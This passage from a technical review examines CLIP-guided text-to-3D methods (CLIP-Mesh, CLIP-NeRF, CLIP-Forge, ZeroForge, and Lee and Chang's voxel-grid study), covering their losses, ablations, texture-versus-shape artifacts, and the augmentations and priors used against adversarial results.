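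A penalty called the Laplacian term also discourages jagged shapes. It measures how far each of the $n$ vertices $v_i$ lies from the average position of its neighbours $N_i$:

$$L_{\delta}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\|v_i-\frac{1}{|N_i|}\sum_{j\in N_i}v_j\Big\|^2$$

The weight of this term starts high, while the optimizer is taking large steps, and falls to a minimum as the shape settles.

A smooth surface with 600 control points cannot represent bricks or wrinkles, so fine detail has to come from the texture map and the normal map, which imitates relief. Each map is 512 by 512 pixels. Khalid and colleagues deliberately used texture in place of some of the shape in CLIP-Mesh, because this keeps the number of geometric variables low while the renders stay detailed. Game artists do the same for speed.

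At each step the program renders 25 views from random directions around the object, none of them from below. It draws the elevation from a distribution that favours low angles, with an average of about 17 degrees and only 3% of views above 50 degrees. Khalid and colleagues explain that the occasional high view colours the upper parts of the object without deforming the shape much.

The program varies the field of view between 30 and 60 degrees and the camera's distance between 3 and 7 units, so the object can appear up to five times wider in one picture than in another. Khalid and colleagues introduced this zooming to encourage changes in shape, but they did not measure its effect separately. It could help, probably because small painted details blur away when the object is only a few dozen pixels wide, while the outline survives. The program also shifts the object off-centre by a random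 amount and, like Dream Fields, puts a random background behind it.

### The full loss and the embedding prior

The full version of CLIP-Mesh adds the diffusion prior, a network that converts a caption's embedding into the embedding of a fitting image. The design comes from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator. As Chao and Gingold describe, DALL-E 2 uses such a prior to turn a caption into an image embedding and a second network to turn that embedding into a picture. CLIP-Mesh leaves out the second network and uses the embedding as a target for its renders.

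Let $e_i$ be the embedding of view $i$ out of $K$ views, $u$ the embedding of the caption and $\hat u$ the image embedding from the prior, all scaled to length 1. With $V_0$ for the control points, $X$ for the texture map and $M$ for the normal map, the program solves

$$\min_{V_0,X,M}\;-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e_i\cdot u\;+\;\lambda_t L_{\delta}\;-\;\alpha\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e_i\cdot\hat u$$

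The first term is the CLIP score, the second is the Laplacian term with its falling weight $\lambda_t$, and the third pulls the renders towards the prior's embedding with strength $\alpha$. If the same CLIP model computes all the embeddings, the two CLIP terms combine into one:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}e_i\cdot(u+\alpha\hat u)$$

The prior shifts the target from the caption's embedding towards that of a plausible picture, without adding a new kind of check on the object. This may well help, because an image whose embedding is as close as possible to the caption's need not look like a photograph. But the target is still the same for every view. The embedding of one picture of a rooster probably contains some information about which side of the rooster is shown, and the loss pulls all 25 views towards that embedding.

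Each shape took 50 minutes on one P100 graphics card. Khalid and colleagues estimate this is 100 times faster than Dream Fields, which they ran at settings that needed more than 24 hours on four newer cards. The runs in Dream Fields' own ablation were much shorter, so the speedup depends a good deal on the settings.

### Why the optimizer paints

Most of the parameters that CLIP-Mesh optimizes control the surface's appearance rather than its shape. The control points have 1,800 coordinates in total, while the texture map and normal map have about 786,000 values each. Moving one control point changes a whole patch of the surface, but the optimizer can change each texture pixel separately. If a small window or an eye at a certain spot would raise the CLIP score, the optimizer can place it precisely by changing the texture but not by moving the control points.

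Recolouring a surface and moving its vertices also affect different parts of the image. If a round object is 300 pixels wide, about 70,000 pixels show its surface and only about 900 lie along its outline. Recolouring can change any of the 70,000 directly. Moving a vertex has its clearest effect on the outline, while further in it only alters the shading and shifts the texture slightly.

The loss also includes a Laplacian term that penalizes shape changes that make the surface more irregular, but it has no term that penalizes a busy texture.

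The shape still changes. Khalid and colleagues show the bare mesh beside the textured one for six prompts, including a brown table and an armchair in the shape of an avocado, and texture alone could not have given a sphere the silhouette of a table. CLIP's gradient does carry information about outlines, but once the outline is roughly right, it does not favor actual relief over a texture that looks like relief.

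### Written words and painted visitors

With nothing to prevent it, the CLIP-Mesh optimizer painted words and people onto the surfaces of some objects. The prompt "mount everest" produced a mountain with the word "Everest" on its side and tip, and "pyramid of giza" produced a pyramid with small people on its sides. Khalid and colleagues list both among the limitations of using an image model to make shapes.

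Writing a word from the prompt on the object is a shortcut that CLIP's training probably created. Web images often contain words from their captions, on signs, labels and book covers, and an encoder that represents these words is better at matching images to captions. A legible "Everest" therefore helps a program maximize the CLIP score, whatever the object's shape. Radiance fields can also produce such text, as in some Dream Fields scenes with floating text.

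The usual augmentations offer little protection because a word is still readable when it is shifted, shrunk slightly or placed on a new background. Testing with a held-out version of CLIP may not expose the problem either, because it learned from the same kind of captioned pictures. Khalid and colleagues found that the text problem eased when they optimized with ViT-B/32 instead of ViT-B/16. They don't explain why, but B/32's larger patches may make small letters harder to distinguish.

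The people on the pyramid appear for a different reason. Photographs of the pyramids often include visitors, so adding people makes the render more typical of pictures with that caption. The caption describes an object, but CLIP scores the whole picture, and the optimizer can only put the rest of the scene on the object's surface.

### Is CLIP biased towards texture?

Khalid and colleagues offer another explanation for the painting, a known texture bias in recognition models such as CLIP. They cite a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, which predates CLIP. The study tested convolutional networks, an older type of image model, trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection.

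The 2019 test used pictures with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a boat filled with the texture of a chair. Its measure, shape bias, is the share of answers naming the shape among those that name either object. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, list 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. They gave the same pictures to CLIP ViT-L/14, which scored about 60%. This version of CLIP therefore favoured shape on the test from the study that CLIP-Mesh cites, though by much less than people do.

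Researchers have since found problems with the test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the picture than the shape does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized pictures did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often could not recognize the cues. In one picture, the texture of an elephant hides the shape of a keyboard.

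Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a simpler procedure, damaging one kind of information in ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy remained. To damage shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3-by-3 grid for overall shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. To damage texture, they smoothed surfaces while keeping edges sharp. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the pictures into 16 categories. The figures are percentages of the accuracy on undamaged pictures.

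| | Overall shape damaged | Local shape damaged | Texture damaged | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| CLIP (Vision Transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |

CLIP lost only about 5% of its accuracy without fine texture and 24% without local shape. Of the networks tested, it came closest to people.

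Two other results support this. Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 pictures in which either the shape or the texture clearly identifies the object. On these pictures, OpenCLIP encoders, open reproductions of CLIP, showed a statistically significant preference for shape in the B/32 and B/16 sizes and a larger one. The same encoders had shown no clear preference on the 2019 pictures. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that image classifiers relied more on shape and less on texture when language guided their training, though these classifiers were not CLIP models.

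One result does show a CLIP-type encoder favouring texture. *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) tested an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on the 2019 pictures repeatedly during training and found a strong early texture bias that then declined steadily. The 3D systems used fully trained encoders, so this result does little to support the explanation.

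The recent evidence makes texture bias an unlikely main cause of texture-only solutions. This evidence is indirect, because all the experiments used photographs or altered photographs rather than half-finished renders, and CLIP may depend more on texture when it scores a lumpy sphere. But texture-only solutions can arise without texture bias. In these experiments, "shape" means outlines and edges in a flat picture, and paint can supply edges. A face drawn on a ball has the contours of a face, so it would be a good match even for an encoder that strongly prefers shape, and the ball's geometry could stay the same.

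The shuffled pictures suggest a further problem for 3D. Both CLIP and people recognized an object almost as well when its pieces were rearranged in a 3-by-3 grid. People would still notice that the picture was scrambled, but the task was only to name the object. CLIP's score is closer to a test of naming the object than to a check that its parts are in the right places. An optimizer can therefore achieve much of the possible score by producing the right parts, wherever they end up, as with the Dream Fields snails whose eye stalks grew out of their shells.

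### What the ablation measured

For their ablation, Khalid and colleagues made one object for each of the 153 COCO captions that Dream Fields had used. They optimized with CLIP ViT-B/16, then computed R-Precision with the same encoder and two others, B/32 and the larger L/14, which were meant as held-out encoders.

| Version (each line adds to the one above) | B/16 (%) | B/32 (%) | L/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
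| Baseline | 75.8 | 41.8 | 50.9 |
| Smooth subdivision surface | 77.7 | 47.7 | 53.5 |
| Random backgrounds | 81.0 | 47.7 | 58.8 |
| Random offsets | 90.1 | 60.5 | 73.2 |
| Renders at 512 by 512 pixels | 92.1 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Embedding prior | 91.5 | 77.7 | 74.5 |

With 153 objects, each figure has a standard error of up to about four points. The random offsets produced the most convincing gain because it appears under all three encoders, at 9 points under B/16, 13 under B/32 and 14 under L/14. A Vision Transformer's patches always lie on the same grid, so a shift would spoil any texture tuned to one alignment with it, which may explain the large gain.

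The last line shows an even more impressive gain for B/32, from 62.7% to 77.7%, but this may not be a held-out score. Khalid and colleagues left the prior out of their comparison with Dream Fields because its training data contained only B/32 embeddings, so they could not train one for B/16. The ablation nevertheless adds the prior to objects optimized with B/16, and they don't state which encoder they used to compare the renders with the prior's output. Each version of CLIP has its own embedding space, so the comparison makes sense only if B/32 also encoded the renders, which would mean it took part in the optimization.

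The uneven gains fit this reading. With the prior added, B/32 ranked the right caption first for about 23 more of the 153 objects, L/14 for six more and B/16 for one fewer. A general improvement in the objects should have raised the three scores more evenly. Part of the gain under B/32 may still be real, but L/14 gives the safer estimate, and its rise of four points is within the margin of error. L/14's score with the prior is also only 1.3 points above its score before the switch to larger renders, which had lowered it.

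The better-supported results are the rises from 41.8% to 62.7% under B/32 and from 50.9% to 70.5% under L/14. Both come from constraints and augmentations, without the prior. Other encoders could recognize the coloured pictures more easily, but these percentages don't measure whether the meshes improved.

### Holes and separate parts

The fixed connections between triangles limit both systems. Text2Mesh keeps whatever holes and handles the supplied mesh has. CLIP-Mesh starts from a sphere, so it cannot open the gaps between the girders of the Eiffel Tower, one of the prompts Khalid and colleagues used.

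It also cannot divide the sphere into separate objects. For "boat and red lighthouse", the user placed two spheres at opposite ends of a sheet of water with a fixed shape and texture. CLIP's gradient determined which sphere became the boat and which became the lighthouse, but the user chose the number of objects.

To partly compensate for missing holes, Khalid and colleagues let the texture map include a transparency channel. The optimizer can then make part of the surface invisible so that the background shows through, but the mesh underneath is still closed.

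## CLIP-NeRF and CLIP-Forge: CLIP inside a trained 3D generator

CLIP-Forge (October 2021) and CLIP-NeRF (December 2021) each use a generator already trained on a collection of objects, so neither relies on CLIP alone. The survey *Text-to-3D Shape Generation* (2024) accordingly places CLIP-Forge among the models that learn from 3D data. CLIP-Forge and CLIP-NeRF are still often discussed alongside Dream Fields. An earlier survey by Chao and Gingold, for example, covers CLIP-Forge and Dream Fields in the same passage.

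### CLIP-NeRF: a radiance field with two codes

*CLIP-NeRF* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2021) edits objects from a single category. For example, a user can start with a car from the generator and ask for a sports car. The method uses a conditional radiance field because an ordinary one describes only one object. One network covers the whole category, and two codes of 128 numbers each specify the individual object. The shape code $z_s$ sets its geometry and the appearance code $z_a$ sets its colours.

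If the network simply received both codes as extra inputs, changing the shape code could also change the colours. CLIP-NeRF therefore lets the shape code act only by deforming a base shape. A small deformation network shifts each of the wave values $\gamma_k(x)$ that the field receives for a point $x$:

$$\gamma_k^*(x,z_s)=\gamma_k(x)+\tanh\big(\Delta_k(x,z_s)\big)$$

The tanh function keeps every shift between −1 and 1, which prevents extreme distortions. The network receives the appearance code only after it has computed the density, so the code cannot change the object's shape.

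Wang and colleagues trained the field adversarially. At each step, the program draws random codes and a random camera position and renders a picture. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these renders from training pictures, while the field learns to make this harder. The training sets contained 150,000 chairs and 10,000 cars, with one picture of each object and no record of the camera position. The generator therefore learned shape only from pictures, though it had many thousands from a single category.

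### The mappers and their loss

Two small networks, the mappers $M_s$ and $M_a$, turn the caption's CLIP embedding $h(y)$ into changes to the codes:

$$z_s=z_s'+M_s(h(y)),\qquad z_a=z_a'+M_a(h(y))$$

Here $z_s'$ and $z_a'$ are the codes before the edit. The change depends only on the caption, so the same caption shifts every car's code by the same amount. This may be why the prompt "wood chair" slightly alters a chair that is already wooden.

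While the mappers train, the radiance field, the discriminator and CLIP all stay frozen. The program draws random codes, a random camera position and a prompt from a fixed list. If $\hat I$ is the picture after a shape edit, the shape mapper minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shape}}=f\big(D(\hat I)\big)+\lambda_c\big(1-s(\hat I,y)\big),\qquad f(x)=-\log\big(1+e^{-x}\big)$$

The first term comes from the discriminator's output $D$. Since $f$ increases with $x$, minimizing this term favors realistic pictures only if $D$ is low for them. The second term is the CLIP distance, which falls as the CLIP similarity $s$ rises, and $\lambda_c$ is its weight. The appearance mapper has the same loss, applied to an edit of $z_a$.

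The loss therefore still includes the discriminator alongside the CLIP distance. Without it, a mapper could shift a code far outside the range the generator handles well, as long as the broken image scored highly with CLIP. But the discriminator receives no caption, so an ordinary car can score as well as a sports car. CLIP-NeRF reports no mappers trained without the discriminator, so its contribution is unmeasured.

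### Results against EditNeRF

EditNeRF, an earlier system from 2021, also edits a conditional radiance field, but the user scribbles on a picture instead of typing. It runs a new optimization for each edit, while CLIP-NeRF needs only one pass through a mapper.

Wang and colleagues compared picture quality using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of two sets of pictures differ, with lower values being better. They computed it on 2,000 pictures before and after editing, leaving out EditNeRF's shape edits because each one needs scribbles from a user. The editing times are averages over 20 pictures and include the time to render one view.

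| | EditNeRF | CLIP-NeRF |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs, FID before and after a colour edit | 36.8 → 40.2 | 47.8 → 49.0 |
| Cars, FID before and after a colour edit | 102.8 → 118.7 | 66.7 → 67.2 |
| Chairs, FID before and after a shape edit | – | 47.8 → 48.4 |
| Cars, FID before and after a shape edit | – | 66.7 → 67.8 |
| Chairs, seconds per colour edit | 15.9 | 0.51 |
| Cars, seconds per colour edit | 16.8 | 1.98 |
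| Chairs, seconds per shape edit | 30.0 | 0.58 |
| Cars, seconds per shape edit | 33.2 | 2.12 |

CLIP-NeRF was between 8 and 52 times faster, and its edits hardly changed the FID. On chairs, EditNeRF's pictures had a better FID even after editing, but it had the advantage of training on 40 views of each of 600 chairs, with known camera positions. A stable FID is also weak evidence that an edit worked, because an edit that changed nothing would leave the FID unchanged.

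A user study tested this more directly. In each of 20 questions, 23 people matched five edited objects to the five prompts used to edit them. They matched 82.1% of the chairs and 81.4% of the cars correctly, compared with an average of 20% for random matching. CLIP-NeRF also accepts an example picture instead of a prompt, and people matched 87.7% of the chairs and 85.9% of the cars correctly when pictures were used. The study included no other system, and participants could match the objects correctly if the five results differed in roughly the right ways, even if none was a close match.

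Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP-NeRF cannot make fine changes to one part of an object or edits that take the object outside the training category. They attribute this to the limited range of the codes and to CLIP itself. An edit can also change things the user did not ask to change. For example, turning a pale car into a sports car may darken it because the sports cars in the training set have stronger colours.

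CLIP-NeRF also applied its CLIP loss to an ordinary radiance field of a single scene, without a learned model of an object category. Recolouring the scene worked, but changing its shape with a text-controlled deformation network did not give satisfactory results. The paper suggests that the CLIP loss may be too weak to guide a shape without the constraint of the learned codes. It gives no measurements, but the outcome resembles that of the mesh systems, where changing colour was the easier way to get a high score.

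### CLIP-Forge: from a picture's embedding to a shape

CLIP-Forge makes new shapes instead of editing existing ones. It uses CLIP's embeddings as the input to its generator and never computes a CLIP score. Sanghi, Chu and colleagues (2021) trained it without captions on 13 categories of ShapeNet objects.

CLIP-Forge first trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each object and reconstructs it. The encoder turns a 32×32×32 grid of filled or empty cells into a shape code $e$ of 128 numbers. The decoder takes this code and any point in space, and predicts whether the point lies inside the object.

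The next step was to connect shape codes to CLIP. Sanghi and colleagues rendered each object from up to 20 viewpoints and computed each picture's CLIP embedding $c$. One embedding can fit many shapes, so they needed a model that gives a range of shape codes for each embedding. They used a normalizing flow, an invertible network that converts shape codes into ordinary Gaussian noise. Each of its five layers splits the code into two parts, $e_1$ and $e_2$, and changes only the second:

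$$z_1=e_1,\qquad z_2=e_2\odot\exp\big(a(c,e_1)\big)+b(c,e_1)$$

Small networks compute the scale $a$ and the shift $b$, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Since $e_1$ passes through unchanged, the program can compute $a$ and $b$ again later and undo the layer exactly. The next layer swaps the two parts. Training maximizes the probability of the real shape codes:

$$\log p(e\mid c)=\log p(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial e}\right|$$

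The first term is larger when the output $z$ lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second term measures how much the flow stretches the space around $e$ and stops the flow from squeezing every code into the centre.

To generate a shape from text, the program replaces the picture's embedding with the caption's, which is possible because CLIP embeds pictures and texts in the same space. The program then draws random noise from a Gaussian, runs the flow backwards to get a shape code, and decodes it. New noise gives another shape for the same caption, and using the centre of the Gaussian instead of random noise gives a typical one.

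None of this involves optimization after training. *CLIP-Sculptor* (Sanghi, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a successor to CLIP-Forge, lists 6.41 milliseconds per shape for CLIP-Forge, 30 minutes for CLIP-Mesh and more than 24 hours for Dream Fields, all on one V100 graphics card. Even the 72-minute runs in Dream Fields' own ablation took several hundred thousand times as long as CLIP-Forge.

### How well the shapes matched their prompts

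Sanghi, Chu and colleagues tested CLIP-Forge with 234 prompts such as "a round chair" and "a monster truck". A classifier trained on the 13 categories assigned 83.3% of the generated shapes to the correct category. Accuracy ranged from 96.9% for cars to 45.5% for loudspeakers. The test measures only whether the category is correct, so a square table generated from the prompt "a round table" would count as a success.

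The CLIP-Forge paper compared its model with two trained on captioned shapes, which reached only 6.8% and 4.3% accuracy. But the captions covered only chairs and tables, and 188 of the 234 prompts named something else. A fairer comparison restricted CLIP-Forge to the same chairs and tables, and its accuracy fell to 30.8%, still well above both captioned models. Most of CLIP-Forge's lead therefore came from having seen more kinds of shapes.

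In a test of finer distinctions, nine crowd workers saw a shape made from a category name, such as "a car", beside one made from a more specific prompt, such as "a truck", and chose the one that fitted the specific prompt better. The majority chose correctly for 70.8% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Eight of the nine picked the right shape for "a circular bench" and none did for "a laboratory bench". For "a wheelchair", CLIP-Forge could not make round wheels, but it joined the chair's legs at the bottom, which was enough for people to choose correctly.

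The shapes have no colour and little detail. Their quality also depends on a threshold, the predicted value above which a point counts as solid. Sanghi, Chu and colleagues used 0.05 in the tests, but for their illustrations they chose the threshold that gave the best-looking shapes in each category.

### Captions and pictures are not interchangeable

CLIP-Forge assumes that a caption's embedding can replace a picture's, but the two may lie far apart. *ISS* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2022) measured the gap on 300 captioned shapes. The average CLIP similarity between a shape's caption and its render was about 0.22, or an angle of 77 degrees. CLIP's training loss permits this because it only requires a picture to be closer to its own caption than to other captions.

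Liu, Dai and colleagues then trained their own network to convert CLIP embeddings of pictures into codes for a shape generator. The network's output was at a cosine distance of 0.21 from the correct code when they gave it a picture's embedding, and 0.45 when they gave it the caption's embedding instead. They did not test CLIP-Forge this way, but it also substitutes text embeddings for picture embeddings and probably loses accuracy similarly.

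Their system, ISS, reduces the mismatch by adjusting the conversion network separately for each caption. It renders the generated shape from several sides and raises the CLIP score for 20 iterations, which takes about 85 seconds. This is enough because ISS starts with a plausible shape instead of haze. CLIP-Sculptor instead adds random noise to the picture embeddings during training to make the generator less sensitive to the mismatch.

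### A Christmas tree from a model that knows lamps

A trained 3D generator largely prevents floating haze. CLIP-Forge's decoder was trained on solid objects, and no CLIP score rewards it for producing anything else. In CLIP-NeRF, a hazy car would not resemble the training pictures, so the discriminator's loss term would penalize it. Lee and Chang likewise expect adversarial results to be less severe when a system has learned from 3D objects. However, the generator can make only the kinds of objects it has learned.

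The caption "Christmas tree" shows the difference, because CLIP-Forge's training set contains no trees. *ZeroForge* (Marshall, Pham and colleagues, 2023) gave CLIP-Forge this caption and got something like a lamp, as it also did with "barbell". CLIP-NeRF would presumably turn the caption into another chair or car, depending on which set it had trained on. Dream Fields is not limited to a learned set of shapes. It could place green needles and baubles wherever they raised the CLIP score, and might produce a tree or a compact lump with a tree's surface.

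Marshall and colleagues then combined the two approaches by training CLIP-Forge's network further to raise the CLIP score of its renders. They used ten captions, five of them for objects outside ShapeNet. Early in training, those five captions still produced ShapeNet-like objects, which gradually deformed into shapes such as a tree or a barbell. In a survey, 65 people saw pairs of the generated shapes and picked the one that matched a given caption 95.4% of the time. The model had trained on the same ten captions, so the survey does not show how it would handle others.

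When Marshall and colleagues repeated the training from random weights, with the same kind of network and CLIP-based loss, they got only blockish shapes without recognizable features. The earlier training on ShapeNet had evidently supplied something that the CLIP score could not. This result applies to one kind of network that had to serve ten captions at once, and CLIP-Mesh did get a table's outline from a sphere. But *Dream3D* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that systems that optimize one object at a time also often failed to produce accurate structures when CLIP guided them from a random start. Its method therefore first generates a complete shape from the caption and begins the optimization there.

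### A plausible shape for the wrong word

A generator limits the damage from a poor score but does not make the score more accurate. Liu, Dai and colleagues found a related limit in CLIP's image embeddings when they took a system that reconstructs a 3D shape from one image, replaced its image encoder with CLIP's, and retrained the decoder. The overlap between the reconstructed and true shapes fell from 47.9% to 40.1%. CLIP's embedding had apparently discarded some shape information that even the retrained decoder could not fully recover.

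The words "spoon" and "fork" have very similar CLIP embeddings, so a spoon also scores fairly well for "fork". When ZeroForge used only CLIP similarity as its loss, the network tended to produce the same simple shape for both words. Marshall and colleagues added a second loss that rewards each shape for matching its own caption better than the other captions in the batch. At its usual strength, the fork still looked much like the spoon. A stronger setting produced tines, though the fork still looked somewhat like a chair. It also distorted the wineglass, because the loss now pushed the wineglass away from the spoon as well.

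## Lee and Chang's study of which safeguards work

CLIP-Forge and CLIP-NeRF got plausible shapes from a trained generator, but could make only the kinds of objects the generator had learned. Lee and Chang's September 2022 study is the most systematic test of pure CLIP guidance. They tested how well hand-written safeguards could replace a trained generator, varying the augmentations, the encoder and the way of storing the object. They compared the results mostly by eye, on a handful of captions.

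### A grid with and without a network

Both of their radiance fields are voxel grids, which store values at regularly spaced points in the scene. The renderer finds the density and colour anywhere else by interpolating between the nearest points.

In the direct grid, each point has one density value and three colour values, which the optimizer can change separately. A grid of about 160 points per side has 16 million of these values. In the network grid, each point has a fixed list of 63 numbers, containing its coordinates and a set of wave values. One small network turns this list into a density and another turns it into a colour. The optimizer changes only the networks' weights, which number fewer than 100,000 in total.

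Both grids start coarse, with about 63 points per side. Over a full run of 15,000 steps, the program doubles the total number of points in each grid four times. The cameras circle the scene as in Dream Fields.

The grids also needed less memory and time than Dream Fields. With CLIP ViT-B/16 and renders of 168 by 168 pixels, either version took about 40 minutes on one graphics card with 48 GB of memory. Dream Fields did not fit on that card and took 2 hours 17 minutes on Google's TPU chips. The direct grid with ViT-B/32 needed only 7 GB and about 20 minutes on a consumer card.

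### The loss and its spherical prior

Lee and Chang combined the CLIP score and the transmittance loss from Dream Fields with several other terms, some of which they used for only part of the run.

| Term | Weight (direct grid / network grid) | Active steps, of 15,000 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 1 / 1 | All | Renders that match the caption |
| Transmittance | 0.5 / 0.5 | All | A mostly empty frame |
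| Entropy | 0.01 / 0.01 | All | Points that are either empty or solid |
| Total variation | 0.1 / 0.2 | 5,000 to 13,000 | Neighbouring points with similar values |
| Spherical prior | 0.05 / 0.2 | 0 to 8,000 | Matter inside a central ball |

The spherical prior is their own addition. It gives each grid point a target opacity, which is 1 inside a ball of radius 1 at the centre of the scene and 0 outside it. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between these targets and the grid's actual opacities $\alpha$. If we treat each opacity as the probability that the point is solid, the loss at one point is

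$$D=\begin{cases}-\log\alpha & \text{inside the ball}\\-\log(1-\alpha) & \text{outside the ball}\end{cases}$$

Lee and Chang introduced this term to keep the object centred and of a regular size. Dream Fields centred the object by moving its camera rays to follow it, but Lee and Chang did not find it easy to shift and scale a grid in the same way.

On its own, the prior would produce a solid ball. In a run for a vase of flowers, a faint round halo surrounded the object while the prior was active, and Lee and Chang switched the prior off partway through to remove such artifacts. The total variation term also needed a schedule. At the start, when nearly every density is close to zero, it would keep them all there because it favors smoothness. Near the end, it would blur edges and textures.

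### Adding the augmentations one at a time

The study tested three kinds of augmentation. The first, DiffAug, shifts the colours, moves the picture sideways and blanks out a patch. FuseDream had already used it against adversarial images. The second puts the random backgrounds from Dream Fields behind the object, and the third is the random perspective tilt from Text2Mesh. With all three on, the program makes eight DiffAug versions of each render and places each on eight backgrounds, so CLIP scores 64 pictures per step.

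Without augmentation, the direct grid gave noisy results that did not resemble the caption. The spherical prior could concentrate matter near the centre but did not affect how it looked.

With DiffAug alone, suitable textures began to appear, but the matter was scattered in specks. This fits how DiffAug works, since it discourages patterns tuned to exact colours and positions but leaves the background plain, so the gaps between the specks don't show.

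Random backgrounds alone had nearly the opposite effect. The matter gathered into something like a single object, because any gap let a distracting pattern show through. Objects matched their captions more clearly with both DiffAug and random backgrounds than with either alone.

The perspective tilt removed stray background texture around an apple tree, but it made a plate of food overly smooth, almost like a cartoon. Lee and Chang thought the results for many captions looked better without the tilt, but they kept it for the direct grid because choosing augmentations separately for every caption was impractical. They left it out for the network grid, which produced clean backgrounds with only the other two augmentations.

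### Why the scene stayed empty

When Lee and Chang switched off the spherical prior but kept the augmentations, no object appeared. Density stayed near zero everywhere, as did the gradients they recorded for density and colour. With the prior on, objects formed even under all three augmentations.

The formulas explain much of this. The grid stores a raw value $v$ at each point and converts it to a density with the softplus function, $\sigma=\log(1+e^{v})$. When $v$ is very negative, $\sigma\approx e^{v}$, and the opacity of a segment of length $\delta$ is $\alpha\approx\delta e^{v}$. This gives

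$$\frac{\partial\alpha}{\partial v}\approx\alpha,\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log\alpha)}{\partial v}\approx-1$$

CLIP's gradient reaches $v$ only through the opacity, so it shrinks with $\alpha$. At a point that is 0.1% opaque, the gradient is roughly a thousandth of what a full unit of opacity would give. The colour gradient shrinks in the same way. The spherical prior's gradient stays at about −1 however empty the point is, so the prior keeps adding matter until there is enough for CLIP's gradient to have an effect.

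This does not explain why the augmentations made the difference. With neither the augmentations nor the prior, the direct grid at least filled with floating clouds. Lee and Chang suggest that augmentations make the CLIP score a more discontinuous function of the scene, so no direction improves it. The gradients may instead cancel. On a plain background, the same faint pattern can raise the score at every step and slowly build up. On 64 altered copies, the change to a nearly invisible patch that would raise the score probably differs from copy to copy, so the average is close to zero.

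The recorded gradients aren't enough to answer the question, because near-zero gradients would keep a scene empty, but any empty scene also produces them. Either way, the augmentations that helped most against incoherent results also stopped the object from forming unless another term added the initial matter to the scene. Dream Fields had avoided empty scenes by gradually raising its transmittance target.

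### Which encoder to follow

Next, Lee and Chang kept the direct grid and changed the version of CLIP that guided it.

| Image encoder | Result |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and the larger RN50x4 | Very noisy, with vague traces of the caption |
| ViT-B/32 | Coherent, with the subject separate from stray texture |
| ViT-B/16 | Coherent, with more detail, as in a bonsai and a pizza |
| ViT-L/14 | Noisy and incoherent |

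ViT-L/14's failure was surprising because it is the largest of these encoders and usually the most accurate at recognizing photographs. Lee and Chang hypothesize that adversarial images become easier to find once an encoder passes a certain size, and that ViT-L/14 may be overfitted to texture at the expense of overall structure. They attribute the Vision Transformers' advantage over the ResNets to their cutting the picture into patches, which may help them separate structure from texture.

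The pictures show that ViT-L/14 was a poor guide for these captions at these settings, but they are weaker evidence for the explanation. ViT-L/14 differs from ViT-B/16 in patch size as well as network size, and Lee and Chang seem to have given it only half as many augmented copies per step. ResNet-50 is one of the smallest CLIP encoders and was noisy too, so size alone cannot explain the noise. The comparison has no scores, so it does not measure how far each encoder's own score rose while a held-out encoder's stayed flat, which would be a more direct sign of fooling.

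Later work on flat images also gives reason for doubt. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) generated pictures by optimizing them against frozen CLIP models. They found that encoders other than Vision Transformers worked about as well, so the ResNets' trouble may have come from Lee and Chang's set-up. They also found that some CLIP models made particularly bad generators "without any obvious reason why".

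### A small encoder and a large one together

ViT-L/14 was more useful as a second encoder. Lee and Chang first optimized the object with ViT-B/32 or ViT-B/16 alone. After 5,000 of the 15,000 steps, they added the ViT-L/14 score with a weight of 0.5. The flowers and the bonsai had finer detail than with either encoder alone. The pizza got worse, perhaps because the two encoders gave high scores to different pizzas and their gradients conflicted.

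Lee and Chang think the smaller encoder gives the object a good start, which keeps the larger one from producing adversarial results. But in their experiment ViT-L/14 was paired with the smaller encoder and also started from a half-finished object instead of haze, so either change could explain the improvement. Switching from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 alone at step 5,000 would show which one mattered.

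For flat images, Fort and Whitaker combined three encoders of the same size, ViT-B/32, and judged that this improved the pictures only marginally. *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) compared the same method with one encoder and with three on COCO captions. The FID, where lower is better, fell from 161.8 with one encoder to 121.6 with three. This suggests a larger benefit than Fort and Whitaker saw, although both values are poor.

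### Why a network gives better shapes

The direct grid and the network grid got the same kind of guidance, but the direct grid's shapes often did not resemble real objects, even though its textures suited the captions. Its honey jar was incomplete, while the network grid's was whole. For a caption about a bag of trash and a park bench, the direct grid made only the bag, while the network grid made both. The network grid also had better retrieval scores. Both versions failed on some captions. The failures included an orange bike and an aircraft door, and animals had the wrong geometry.

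The main reason is probably that each weight in a network affects many points at once, as in Dream Fields. The small networks can still represent fine detail, but an isolated speck requires a precise combination of weights, while a smooth region of similar density is easy to produce. The network therefore acts as a regularizer without adding a term to the loss.

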